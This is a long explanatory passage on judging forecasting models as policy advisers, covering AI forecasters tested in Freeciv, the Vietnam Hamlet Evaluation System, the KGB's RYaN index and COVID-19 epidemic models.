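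Freeciv's civilisations also follow fixed rules, whereas a foreign government may change its plans when it expects a treaty. But language models were trained on far more text about taxes and treaties than about Freeciv, so they may estimate the size of real policy effects better than these scores suggest. Li and colleagues say their results don't validate policy advice for human societies. The results do give a ministry grounds to ask for separate evidence when a seller offers a good forecasting record as proof that its system can estimate the effects of policies or simulate them in hundreds of scenarios.

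### Forecasts over 25 years

In the Freeciv experiments, forecasts also got worse further into the future. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns, worse than if they had always said 50%. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper cited by Lee and colleagues, looked at forecasts of a civilisation's treasury. In the longest-range forecasts, the model gave the treasury only a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but the treasury did so about half the time. A finance minister relying on such forecasts would greatly underestimate the risk of a shortfall.

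*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a July 2026 blog post, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting accuracy has a limit, and compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. But some things change slowly enough that forecasters may be able to predict them decades ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts of two such variables. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all these forecasts. They compared specialists in each subject with well-educated people from other fields, and both groups with a rule that used the average frequency of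 change as the probability for every country. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table gives Brier scores on the 0–1 scale.

| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | Average-frequency rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
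| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Average-frequency rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Everyone's scores worsened with time, partly because more had changed by then. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had a positive answer after five years, compared with 12% after 25. Low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare, so the comparison with the rule is more informative. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half the rule's after 25 years. On borders, forecasters' error was a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and specialists did no better than other forecasters.

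The nuclear specialists' success is real but rests on very few events. They gave an average probability of 72% to the 25-year changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. But the changes involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they appeared in both years. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI in the 2030s is unlikely to be slow-moving.

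### How many answers it takes

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The proliferation specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%, and the specialists scored better because no nuclear war occurred. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues write that we can't know whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so going that long without one is only weak evidence against a 5% annual risk.

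Testing an adviser's small probabilities takes many separate answers. Suppose a minister should act on any risk above 8%, and her adviser gives many events a probability of 5%. If such events really happen 5% of the time, she is right to do nothing. If they happen 10% of the time, she should have acted on all of them. The number of answered questions she needs to tell which adviser she has is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 185

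The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a good adviser to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bad one. Among 185 events, we would expect about nine to happen if the adviser is good and about 18 if the adviser is bad. With 20 questions, the expected numbers would be one and two, which are too close to tell a good adviser from a bad one reliably.

All 185 must be independent questions to which the adviser gave 5%. If they come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within each group, 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many are needed, or about 520. One surprise in AI progress can determine the answers to a whole group of questions at once, as forecasters who underestimated that progress found.

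ForecastBench can supply enough answers to test an AI adviser on ordinary events, but strategic questions often take too long to resolve or come up too rarely. A government that asked ten independent questions a year, each with a ten-year deadline and a 5% forecast, would need more than 18 years to ask enough of them and another ten to get the last answers, by which time the adviser would be long obsolete. Some questions, such as one about the first treaty of its kind, come up only once. Even patient record-keeping can fail, because long-range forecasts are often too vague to check and the data needed to check them may disappear, as Open Philanthropy notes.

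A minister can look at the adviser's record on related short-term questions and test whether its answers contradict one another. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. One method that Yuan and colleagues tried removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

### An unwelcome answer about a treaty

Alexander got forecasts of 1% from FutureSearch's system and 2.2% from Preseen's for a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. Nobody can check which is more accurate. By the same formula, it would take about 700 answered questions to tell an adviser whose "1%" events happen 1% of the time from one whose "1%" events happen 2.2% of the time.

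Alexander, who wants the treaty, admits to an "uh oh" moment when he saw the numbers. He pointed to the AI experts' better record on AI, and he also decided that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. The objection about unfamiliar questions is sound, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. If the systems are unreliable on such questions, the true chance could be 10% or 0.1%.

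He had more readily accepted another answer in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, when he asked both systems whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and he was pleased that this agreed with a human superforecaster's 5% to 10%. That question also concerned a strange event many years away, though he had the human forecast for comparison. He concedes that rejecting the treaty forecasts was "a bad look", since he had just been writing about people too stubborn to trust such systems and had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview.

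A leader who doubts only unwelcome forecasts will end up more confident in her plans than if she had no adviser, because welcome forecasts will raise her confidence and unwelcome ones won't lower it. Before seeing a forecast, she can guard against this by writing down how much weight she will give it. If she would discount a 1% forecast because treaties of this kind are unprecedented, she should discount a 40% forecast just as heavily.

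Leaders deciding whether to campaign for the treaty need to know how much a campaign would raise its chances, which is a causal question, and how much the treaty would be worth. They can't learn either from a 1% forecast, even if it is correct. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 2% could easily be worthwhile if the treaty prevented a catastrophe.

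## Two Cold War models that leaders trusted too far

Governments used computer models on questions without checkable answers long before language models existed. During the Vietnam War, American officials used one to measure how much of the country the South Vietnamese government controlled. From 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, used another to judge whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States into a nuclear attack. Each model combined thousands of smaller judgements into a single figure that no event could clearly show to be wrong.

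### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 and covered more than 12,000 hamlets. The American officer who advised each district filled in a questionnaire on its hamlets, according to Ctrl + All's *Glossary* (2024), part of a website about the system's surviving computer files. The *Hamlet Evaluation System (HAMLA) Files, 1967* hold a monthly record for each hamlet, with its population, its location, and answers about security, politics and the local economy.

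In the first version, the adviser graded a hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators. Half covered the military activity of the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas), their political activity, and the government's defences. The rest covered local administration, health and education, and the economy. The average became the hamlet's overall grade. Officials counted hamlets graded A, B or C as "relatively secure" and those graded D or E as contested, and put hamlets under Viet Cong control in a separate category, V. The headline figure was the share of South Vietnam's population living in relatively secure places.

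Averaging could produce odd results. Suppose A is worth 5 points and E is worth 1, and an adviser gives a hamlet a D on all nine war indicators and a B on the other nine. Its average is

(9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3

which is a C, so its people count as relatively secure although the adviser thinks the war there is going badly. A clinic and a good harvest have offset the guerrillas. Someone in Washington who saw only the national percentage couldn't tell how many hamlets had earned their C in this way.

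Advisers also had far too much to grade. Can Giuoc, a district south of Saigon, had 183 hamlets, and grading each one on every indicator would have meant 3,294 judgements a month. Many of these judgements were about places where an American could not safely go and depended on what Vietnamese officials told him.

Those officials had targets to meet. Near the end of the 1966 pacification programme, Can Giuoc's authorities prepared to declare three hamlets pacified after government teams had worked there for about ten weeks. The American advisers doubted that much had changed, but the Vietnamese district chief was satisfied that the hamlets met the six official criteria. The senior American adviser explained that the Vietnamese were anxious to finish that year's hamlets and start on the next year's. This checklist came before the letter grades, but the same people would supply much of the information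 for both.

The advisers had a similar problem. Most served for about a year, and the grades were the most visible record of what their district had achieved in that time. An adviser who lowered a hamlet from B to D also made his own work look worse. Some advisers complained of pressure to show progress. How much this pressure raised the national figure is hard to say, because nobody knows what grades the advisers would have given without it.

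### Before and after Tet

In late 1967 the American government tried to persuade the public that it was winning by citing the system's finding that about two-thirds of the population was relatively secure. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. The figure then fell to about 60%, recovered within the year, and reached roughly 90% by the end of 1969.

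The grades described conditions in the hamlets during the past month, not whether the enemy could gather forces for a surprise attack on the cities, so the offensive does not prove they were worthless, as is often claimed. Their fall afterwards shows that advisers were willing to report bad news when it was obvious. Officials mistakenly treated a measure of local conditions as a forecast of the war. They also relied on the figure before anyone had finished checking it. The Army ordered a study in February 1967, but the final report, the Army Concept Team in Vietnam's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), is dated 1 May 1968, three months after Tet.

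In 1970 the Americans changed the method. Advisers now answered more factual multiple-choice questions, and a computer turned the answers into grades by rules the advisers did not see. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, though an adviser could still slant his answers.

In this later version, the computer calculated a precise score and then rounded it to a letter, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades. The lower grade made a hamlet more likely to be bombed. Because the letter was partly arbitrary, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin could measure the effect of bombing by comparing hamlets on either side of the rounding points. In 2018, using the underlying answers, they found that bombing had increased Viet Cong activity, which commanders who used the letters had missed.

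### An index of Soviet strength

The main public account of the Soviet model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the American president. The government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The review calls the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack," but most historians write RYaN.

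In the late 1970s, by the board's account, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The resulting model had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo received a report every month.

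The model set American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it:

index = 100 × Soviet strength / American strength

The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board also repeats a claim, whose source the censors removed, that a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks.

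At first some in the KGB hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. That is the only dated score in the board's report, so nobody without access to the Russian archives can say how quickly the index fell or whether it jumped after particular events. *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer's 1997 study for the CIA, adds that the KGB used a computer program to make an estimate in early 1981 and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Fischer's source for this is a 1995 newspaper article.

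The index could fall without any Soviet decline. If the Soviet Union started at 60 and stood still while American strength grew by a third, the score would be 60/1.33, or 45. It also depended on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 80% of American military strength and 20% of American economic strength. If military strength counted for 40% of the total, the index would be

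0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44

If it counted for 30%, the index would be 38. A disagreement among experts about whether tanks or factories matter more could therefore move the index across the danger line, and a Politburo member reading the monthly figure would not see the disagreement.

A score of 45 was not a probability, so to get from the index to a warning of war, the KGB had to assume that the United States might attack once it was strong enough. Its analysts assumed this at the outset, so data on grain or missiles could not test it. The board thinks an accurate model would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. The index may therefore have been roughly right about Soviet weakness, even though the conclusion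 about American intentions was wrong.

The board suspects that a numerical model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It found no evidence that they tied the model to military plans, and says the model's influence on the Politburo is unclear.

### Signs that fitted the theory

RYaN was also the name of a worldwide search for signs of an attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it to his officers in May 1981 and asserted that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. In February 1983, officers in London received instructions to watch nuclear sites, officials and evacuation routes. By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of them about activity in the White House car park, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's introduction to the files of the Stasi, the East German security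 service.

Some indicators were poorly chosen. Moscow asked its London officers to monitor the price paid to blood donors because it thought the price would rise before a war, but British donors are not paid. Fischer traces this kind of thinking to 1941, when Stalin ignored detailed warnings of the German invasion. Soviet intelligence had been watching mutton prices, expecting Germany to slaughter sheep for winter coats, but Hitler planned to win before winter. Later Soviet leaders were determined not to be surprised again, and Fischer says RYaN deliberately looked for the worst case.

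Officers had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new. According to the board, most of the officers working on RYaN in London did not believe that an attack was coming. In March 1984 they sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked as strategically important. They also reported a local blood drive, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The cables seldom included context or a specific source. Leaders who were already worried asked for more reports, which worried them further.

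A little arithmetic shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and a newspaper story is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming. The story raises the chance to about 2%. If ten officers send in versions of the same story and an analyst treats them as independent, the odds double ten times:

(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3

which is a probability of 91%. The KGB may never have combined reports in this way, but a system that didn't record where they came from would have had no protection against it. An AI adviser that reads both the newspapers and the embassy cables based on them could make the same mistake.

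The evidence for this story comes largely from the KGB's London office and one officer there, Oleg Gordievsky, who was spying for Britain. For a long time he was the West's only source on RYaN. Fischer finds him credible on the whole, and two other former KGB officers later supported his account of the programme. But Gordievsky also made accusations that he had to withdraw, and his report of a spy at a British listening post in Cyprus led to a trial that collapsed.

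It is even less certain that the London reports affected the index. The board says that trivial information entered "the data base", but Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that there were probably two separate systems, one at the Ministry of Defence that compared the two countries' strength and one at the KGB that was supposed to process the warning signs. On this reading, Gordievsky confused them and the Americans repeated his error. The Stasi files can't settle the question. If Colom Piella is right, a report about blood donors could have frightened someone in Moscow without changing the figure of 45.

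### How close was Able Archer to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise was held every year, but this one used new communication procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Gordievsky later wrote that on 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent cable that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that a countdown to attack might have begun. He thought the world had come closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

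The board's best evidence that the Soviets were alarmed is their military activity. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. They suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter and put some forces on 30-minute readiness around the clock. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". But it noted that American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war, and it found it difficult to judge how worried the Soviets were.

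Fischer, who wrote before the board's report became public, accepts that Soviet leaders feared an attack in these years but doubts that the exercise alarmed the Kremlin. An American expert asked several senior Soviet officials about Able Archer, and none had heard of it. The Soviet ambassador to Washington discussed the wider threat of war at length in his memoirs without mentioning the exercise. The urgent cable is also missing from the RYaN documents that Gordievsky published.

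The National Security Archive (2015), an American research group, spent 12 years getting the board's report released and presented it as proof that the scare was real. In a later, more careful summary, the National Security Archive (2018) says there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the confrontation raised the risk of war by miscalculation. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the scare, has never accepted that it was so dangerous. He argued that the agency knew Soviet military routines well enough to tell real preparations from forces "just rattling their pots and pans" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

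Colom Piella goes furthest and says there was no nuclear crisis, because RYaN wasn't yet working. RYaN first appears in the Stasi's records in January 1983, and much of its organisation came later. The best document for this view is *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), in which Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, recorded talks held nine months after the exercise. The KGB had created a division to run RYaN only that July, and its structure was still provisional. A KGB general told the East Germans that the indicators needed revising and that a large number of Western activities might deceive them.

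This is strong evidence that Moscow did not receive an attack warning from a finished computer system in November 1983. It is weaker evidence that RYaN had no effect. Moscow had been demanding reports since at least February, in instructions that Colom Piella accepts as authentic, and officers can send alarming cables without a working computer to process them. Colom Piella also acknowledges that nobody has satisfactorily explained the unusual Soviet military movements.

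The index probably mattered less than the fears that led to it. If it was falling towards 45 in 1984, it was presumably still above the danger line of 40 during the exercise. The leaders also had other reasons to be afraid. Since early 1981, American aircraft had been flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment. The new Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks, and the KGB calculated that they could reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes. Wolf found Andropov already gloomy about nuclear war in February 1980. The model had been running for a year by then and could have influenced him, but his job and his memories of 1941 were reason enough for anxiety, which the model may have made look like a scientific result.

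American analysts, who had no such model, also made an error. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the analysts should have given several explanations for Soviet behavior, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. Under the cost-loss rule, even a 20% chance that the Soviet fears were real would have justified a minor precaution such as scaling back a military exercise.

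### Why nobody corrected the numbers

Leaders could not check either model against a clear outcome. No one ever learned a hamlet's true grade, so an adviser could grade too generously for a year without anyone proving it. Soviet leaders could read the absence of an American attack as a sign that the model was wrong, that the index had not yet fallen far enough, or that their own preparations had deterred the enemy.

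The board believes that by the autumn of 1984 the Politburo was probably reconsidering because the expected attack had not come, and KGB officers noticed that Moscow's demands were becoming a ritual. But RYaN still ranked third among the KGB's priorities in 1989, and the agency's last director cancelled it only in 1991. Adding a new indicator had always been easier than abandoning the whole theory, and by then RYaN had its own staff and reporting schedule.

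The London cables are the clearer example of incentives corrupting a model's inputs. It is documented that people sent reports they did not believe because their superiors wanted them, although the effect on the index is unknown. In Vietnam, the grades clearly entered the headline figure, but the size of any distortion is unknown.

A government that builds an AI adviser on its own officials' reports could have the same trouble, however well the AI reasons. The reform of 1970 suggests one partial remedy: collect facts from people who don't know how the system will score them. Another is to add narrower questions whose answers can be checked later. A commander could have asked each adviser for the probability of an attack on a particular hamlet in the next month, and the KGB could have asked its London officers whether American bases in Britain would go on alert within 30 days. The answers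 would not have shown who was winning the war or what President Reagan intended, but after a year or so headquarters would have known which officers were exaggerating.

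## Epidemic models in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, two epidemic models reached heads of government within about two weeks of each other. Imperial College London's Report 9, dated 16 March, projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow the epidemic. Later that month, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released a model projecting that American deaths would soon peak and then fall quickly. Unlike the KGB's index, both models projected deaths, which officials count. But the count could not show whether Imperial's projection was right, because governments acted to prevent those deaths.

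### How Imperial's simulation worked

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a program written for influenza planning. It simulates each person in a country, using census data to give them ages and households, and assigns them to schools and workplaces. Infected people pass the virus to others at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections in each setting. An infected person's chance of dying rises steeply with age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80.

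Two assumptions largely determined the headline figure. Each early case would infect 2.4 other people on average, which in the simulation led to 81% of the population catching the virus, and 0.9% of those infected would die. For a population of about 65 million, that gives

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

which is close to the simulation's 510,000. A minister's staff could have checked the scale of the warning in a minute without understanding the software. The American figure was 2.2 million.

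*CovidSim Report 9*, released later by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the results tables, with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme that tests whether research code gives the published results. This is good evidence that the numbers followed from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions were right.

The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. The table gives its results for Britain, assuming each early case infects 2.4 people. The ranges depend on how many intensive care cases trigger restrictions and how far cases must fall before the restrictions end.

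| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s (three months) | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance everyone (on and off for two years) | 85,000–100,000 | About twice capacity |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–51,000 | Within capacity |

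Ferguson and colleagues called the second policy mitigation, because it slows the epidemic without stopping it. The last two aim for suppression, in which each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. The team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, although distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months or more. Their analysis left out the economic cost.

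### What "510,000 deaths" meant

The figure answered the question of what would happen if neither the government nor the public responded, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves considered unlikely. A forecast would have weighed each possible response by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had seen a 5% chance of no response, a 35% chance of mitigation and a 60% chance of a suppression policy that led to 30,000 deaths. Their average forecast would have been

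0.05 × 510,000 + 0.35 × 250,000 + 0.60 × 30,000 = 131,000

and they could have published it beside the 510,000 without contradicting themselves. Critics who point out that far fewer than 510,000 people died have refuted a forecast that nobody made.

The scenario closest to what Britain did, with school closures and distancing for everyone, was too optimistic. It projected at most 51,000 deaths over two years, and Britain passed that number before the end of 2020. This isn't a clean test of the model either, because the government introduced and lifted restrictions on its own schedule. But the model did have an important gap, because it didn't explicitly include care homes or infections caught in hospital. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) acknowledges that this was true of all the models his advisory group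 used before the lockdown.

Countries that did little offer a rough check on the "nothing" scenario. Ferguson cites Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020. About 0.25% of its population died in November and December, and another 0.2% the following spring. Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths was about 0.8% of the British population. Bulgaria lost more than half that share in two waves, and more deaths followed, so Imperial's figure was at least the right order of magnitude.

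### Policy was already moving

The dates don't fit well with the popular story that Report 9 shocked the British government into a lockdown. Since February, the modellers had been giving their results to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that advises ministers in a crisis.

According to Ferguson, on 25 February SAGE saw results from the same simulation suggesting that aggressive measures might stop the epidemic growing while they lasted. The Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, worried that such measures would delay the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE asked mainly for policies that would flatten the peak without causing a second one. On 3 March, Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine presented separate models of mitigation with similar results. According to a summary paper at the meeting,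 hospital demand would still greatly exceed supply in the reasonable worst case.

A week later Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed one of them that if the numbers were unacceptable, "that message needs to come down from the top now". On 13 March he asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they told SAGE for the first time that hospitals could not. The Imperial team finished Report 9 two days later.

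On 16 March the government's emergency committee heard that it should take further action "on the basis of the NHS capacity model", according to minutes quoted in a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The government announced voluntary restrictions that day and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, gave MPs a different reason for the change. In July 2020 he told them that the advice changed because the epidemic was doubling every three days instead of every six or seven (quoted by the blog julesandjames (2023)). At the slower rate, a week's delay roughly doubles the number of infections. At the faster rate it multiplies them by

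2^(7/3) ≈ 5

so a plan that allowed time to choose the best moment for mitigation no longer made sense. Vallance's reason and Ferguson's are compatible, and neither depends on the publication of Report 9. The modelling behind it clearly mattered, since it turned a vague fear about hospitals into a number of beds. But by 16 March the report was mostly a public statement of an argument that the government's advisers had just settled.

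The public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett found that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). The figure is an estimate from Ferguson's own team. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an objection from the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the wording is fair, because the number of lives an earlier lockdown would have saved cannot be observed. But it would very probably have saved many, since infections were doubling every three days.

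### A curve that falls as fast as it rises

IHME's first model did not simulate people catching a virus. Its developers fitted an S-shaped curve to the total number of deaths so far, taking its shape partly from places such as Wuhan, where the first wave had already peaked. The curve has the form

total deaths by day t = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where p is the final number of deaths, β is the day of the peak, α sets the speed, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. The number of new deaths each day is then proportional to

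exp(−α²(t − β)²)

which is a bell curve. Because (t − β) is squared, deaths ten days after the peak must equal deaths ten days before it. Half of all deaths come after the peak, whatever the data look like.

An epidemic need not decline as fast as it grew. Deaths may double every three days before people change their behaviour, but the speed of the decline depends on how much they change it. Suppose restrictions bring the number of people each case infects down to 0.8. With Imperial's figure of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, deaths would take about 20 days to halve. If they had doubled every three days on the way up, nearly seven times as many people would die after the peak as before it, whereas a symmetrical curve would predict equal numbers.

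Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, cited IHME's projections at a briefing in late March, when President Trump extended national distancing guidelines. The model was therefore part of the case for caution at first, but it was a much poorer guide to when the country could reopen, because its curve was built to decline quickly.

### Twenty-eight models on the same questions

A better-tested approach began that April, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted weekly forecasts in a common format, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models, including the ensemble and a simple baseline,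 over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

The forecasts were ranges, so they couldn't be graded with the Brier score, which is for yes-or-no questions. For a 50% interval, meaning one that should contain the outcome half the time, the penalty is the interval's width plus four times the distance by which it misses. If a model predicts 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, its penalty is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. Forecasters can't improve their scores just by giving very wide ranges, because width adds to the penalty, or very narrow ones, because misses add more. Cramer and colleagues combined these penalties over several intervals and divided the result by the score of the baseline, which used the previous week's deaths as its central forecast.

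| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best individual model) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME, later version | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

IHME's later model used a standard method for simulating the spread of infection. Its forecasts were clearly better than the baseline's, but outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals 41% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians had criticized the first version for the same problem in 2020. A hospital manager who stocked enough supplies for the top of the interval would have underestimated her risk of running out.

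Nine of the 26 other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was only slightly better than the best individual model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to finish in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. For most of the period it took the median of the models' forecasts, so one extreme forecast could not change it much. More complicated ways of combining the models were slightly more accurate but less consistent.

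Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths might rise. Forecasting skill was still useful at four weeks, because the baseline's error grew faster than that of many models. Nineteen models beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week.

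The ensemble was least reliable at turning points. It tended to forecast too few deaths when a wave was growing and too many when it was shrinking. In some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside its 95% prediction intervals. It first appeared in June 2020, too late for the decisions made that March. Even if it had been available, it could not have estimated what a lockdown would change over many months, which was the main question at the time.

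### Did politicians ignore the models or obey them?

The case that governments neglected epidemic models is strongest for February and early March 2020. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* concludes that all four governments in the United Kingdom knew that up to 80% of people could catch the virus in the worst case, but failed to act on this, making February a lost month.

SAGE had not advised a lockdown, so ministers were not rejecting its advice. On 5 March its minutes recorded "no scientific grounds to move away from containment", which then meant tracing individual cases and monitoring travellers. Ferguson disagreed but did not press for suppression before 13 March. He thought scientists should not choose such a policy, and he doubted that the country could sustain it. According to Pym, the BBC's health editor, the inquiry found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon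 containment, which it called the wrong approach.

The advisers were also guessing at what ministers would accept. The inquiry's report, as reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), says that the government had not made its objectives clear, and that SAGE's members did not model the implications of a lockdown until mid-March because they thought it would be unpalatable. Ferguson's paper of 25 February partly contradicts this, since it included measures strong enough for suppression. Suppression seems to have appeared in the results but been left out of the questions that followed. Carl Shulman thinks AI advisers would have prevented most of the pandemic's harm, but they could have failed in the same way if officials had asked them only how to flatten the peak.

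The label "reasonable worst case" did more damage. For its worst case, the government assumed that 1% of infected people would die. Ferguson kept telling SAGE that 1% was a likely value, but on 3 March SAGE advised that the true rate was probably lower. Later studies put it at about 1% in the first wave. Ferguson felt that officials were treating the projections as unlikely. An explicit probability, such as a 60% chance that the rate was above 0.8%, would have been harder to misread.

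By the week of 16 March, politicians had similar results from two modelling groups, the health service's admission that it couldn't cope, and the example of Italy. The opposite charge, that they followed a model blindly, therefore fits that week badly. The charge has more merit on economic costs. The inquiry found little evidence of substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. Ministers had detailed estimates of the lives at stake but nothing comparable on what the restrictions would do to jobs or businesses, so they could not weigh the economic harm as carefully as the deaths.

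### Warnings that change the outcome

Cramer and colleagues note that epidemic forecasts can influence the decisions that shape the epidemic. This makes some forecasts impossible to score fairly. Suppose, for example, that hospitals have an 80% chance of being overwhelmed if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it restricts contact. The government will restrict contact if its adviser gives a probability above 50%.

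If the adviser says 80%, the government acts and the true chance falls to 10%. If she says 10%, it does nothing and the true chance is 80%. No single number she can give will be correct. The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty. Saying 80% earns an expected score of

0.1 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.58

which is terrible, even though her warning saved the hospitals. Saying 50% earns 0.25, the best score available, and leaves the government doing nothing. A ministry that paid advisers by their Brier scores on such questions would be paying them not to warn it.

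To keep a warning from being marked wrong when the government acts on it, leaders can ask for a conditional forecast for each choice. The adviser can then say "80% if you do nothing, 10% if you act" and be right about both. If the government acts, officials score only the 10% forecast and leave the warning unscored. The Forecast Hub had asked its teams for forecasts that allowed for every change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues say most models in practice assumed a particular course of events, often without stating it. Nobody can tell which forecasts still apply unless the teams record those assumptions.

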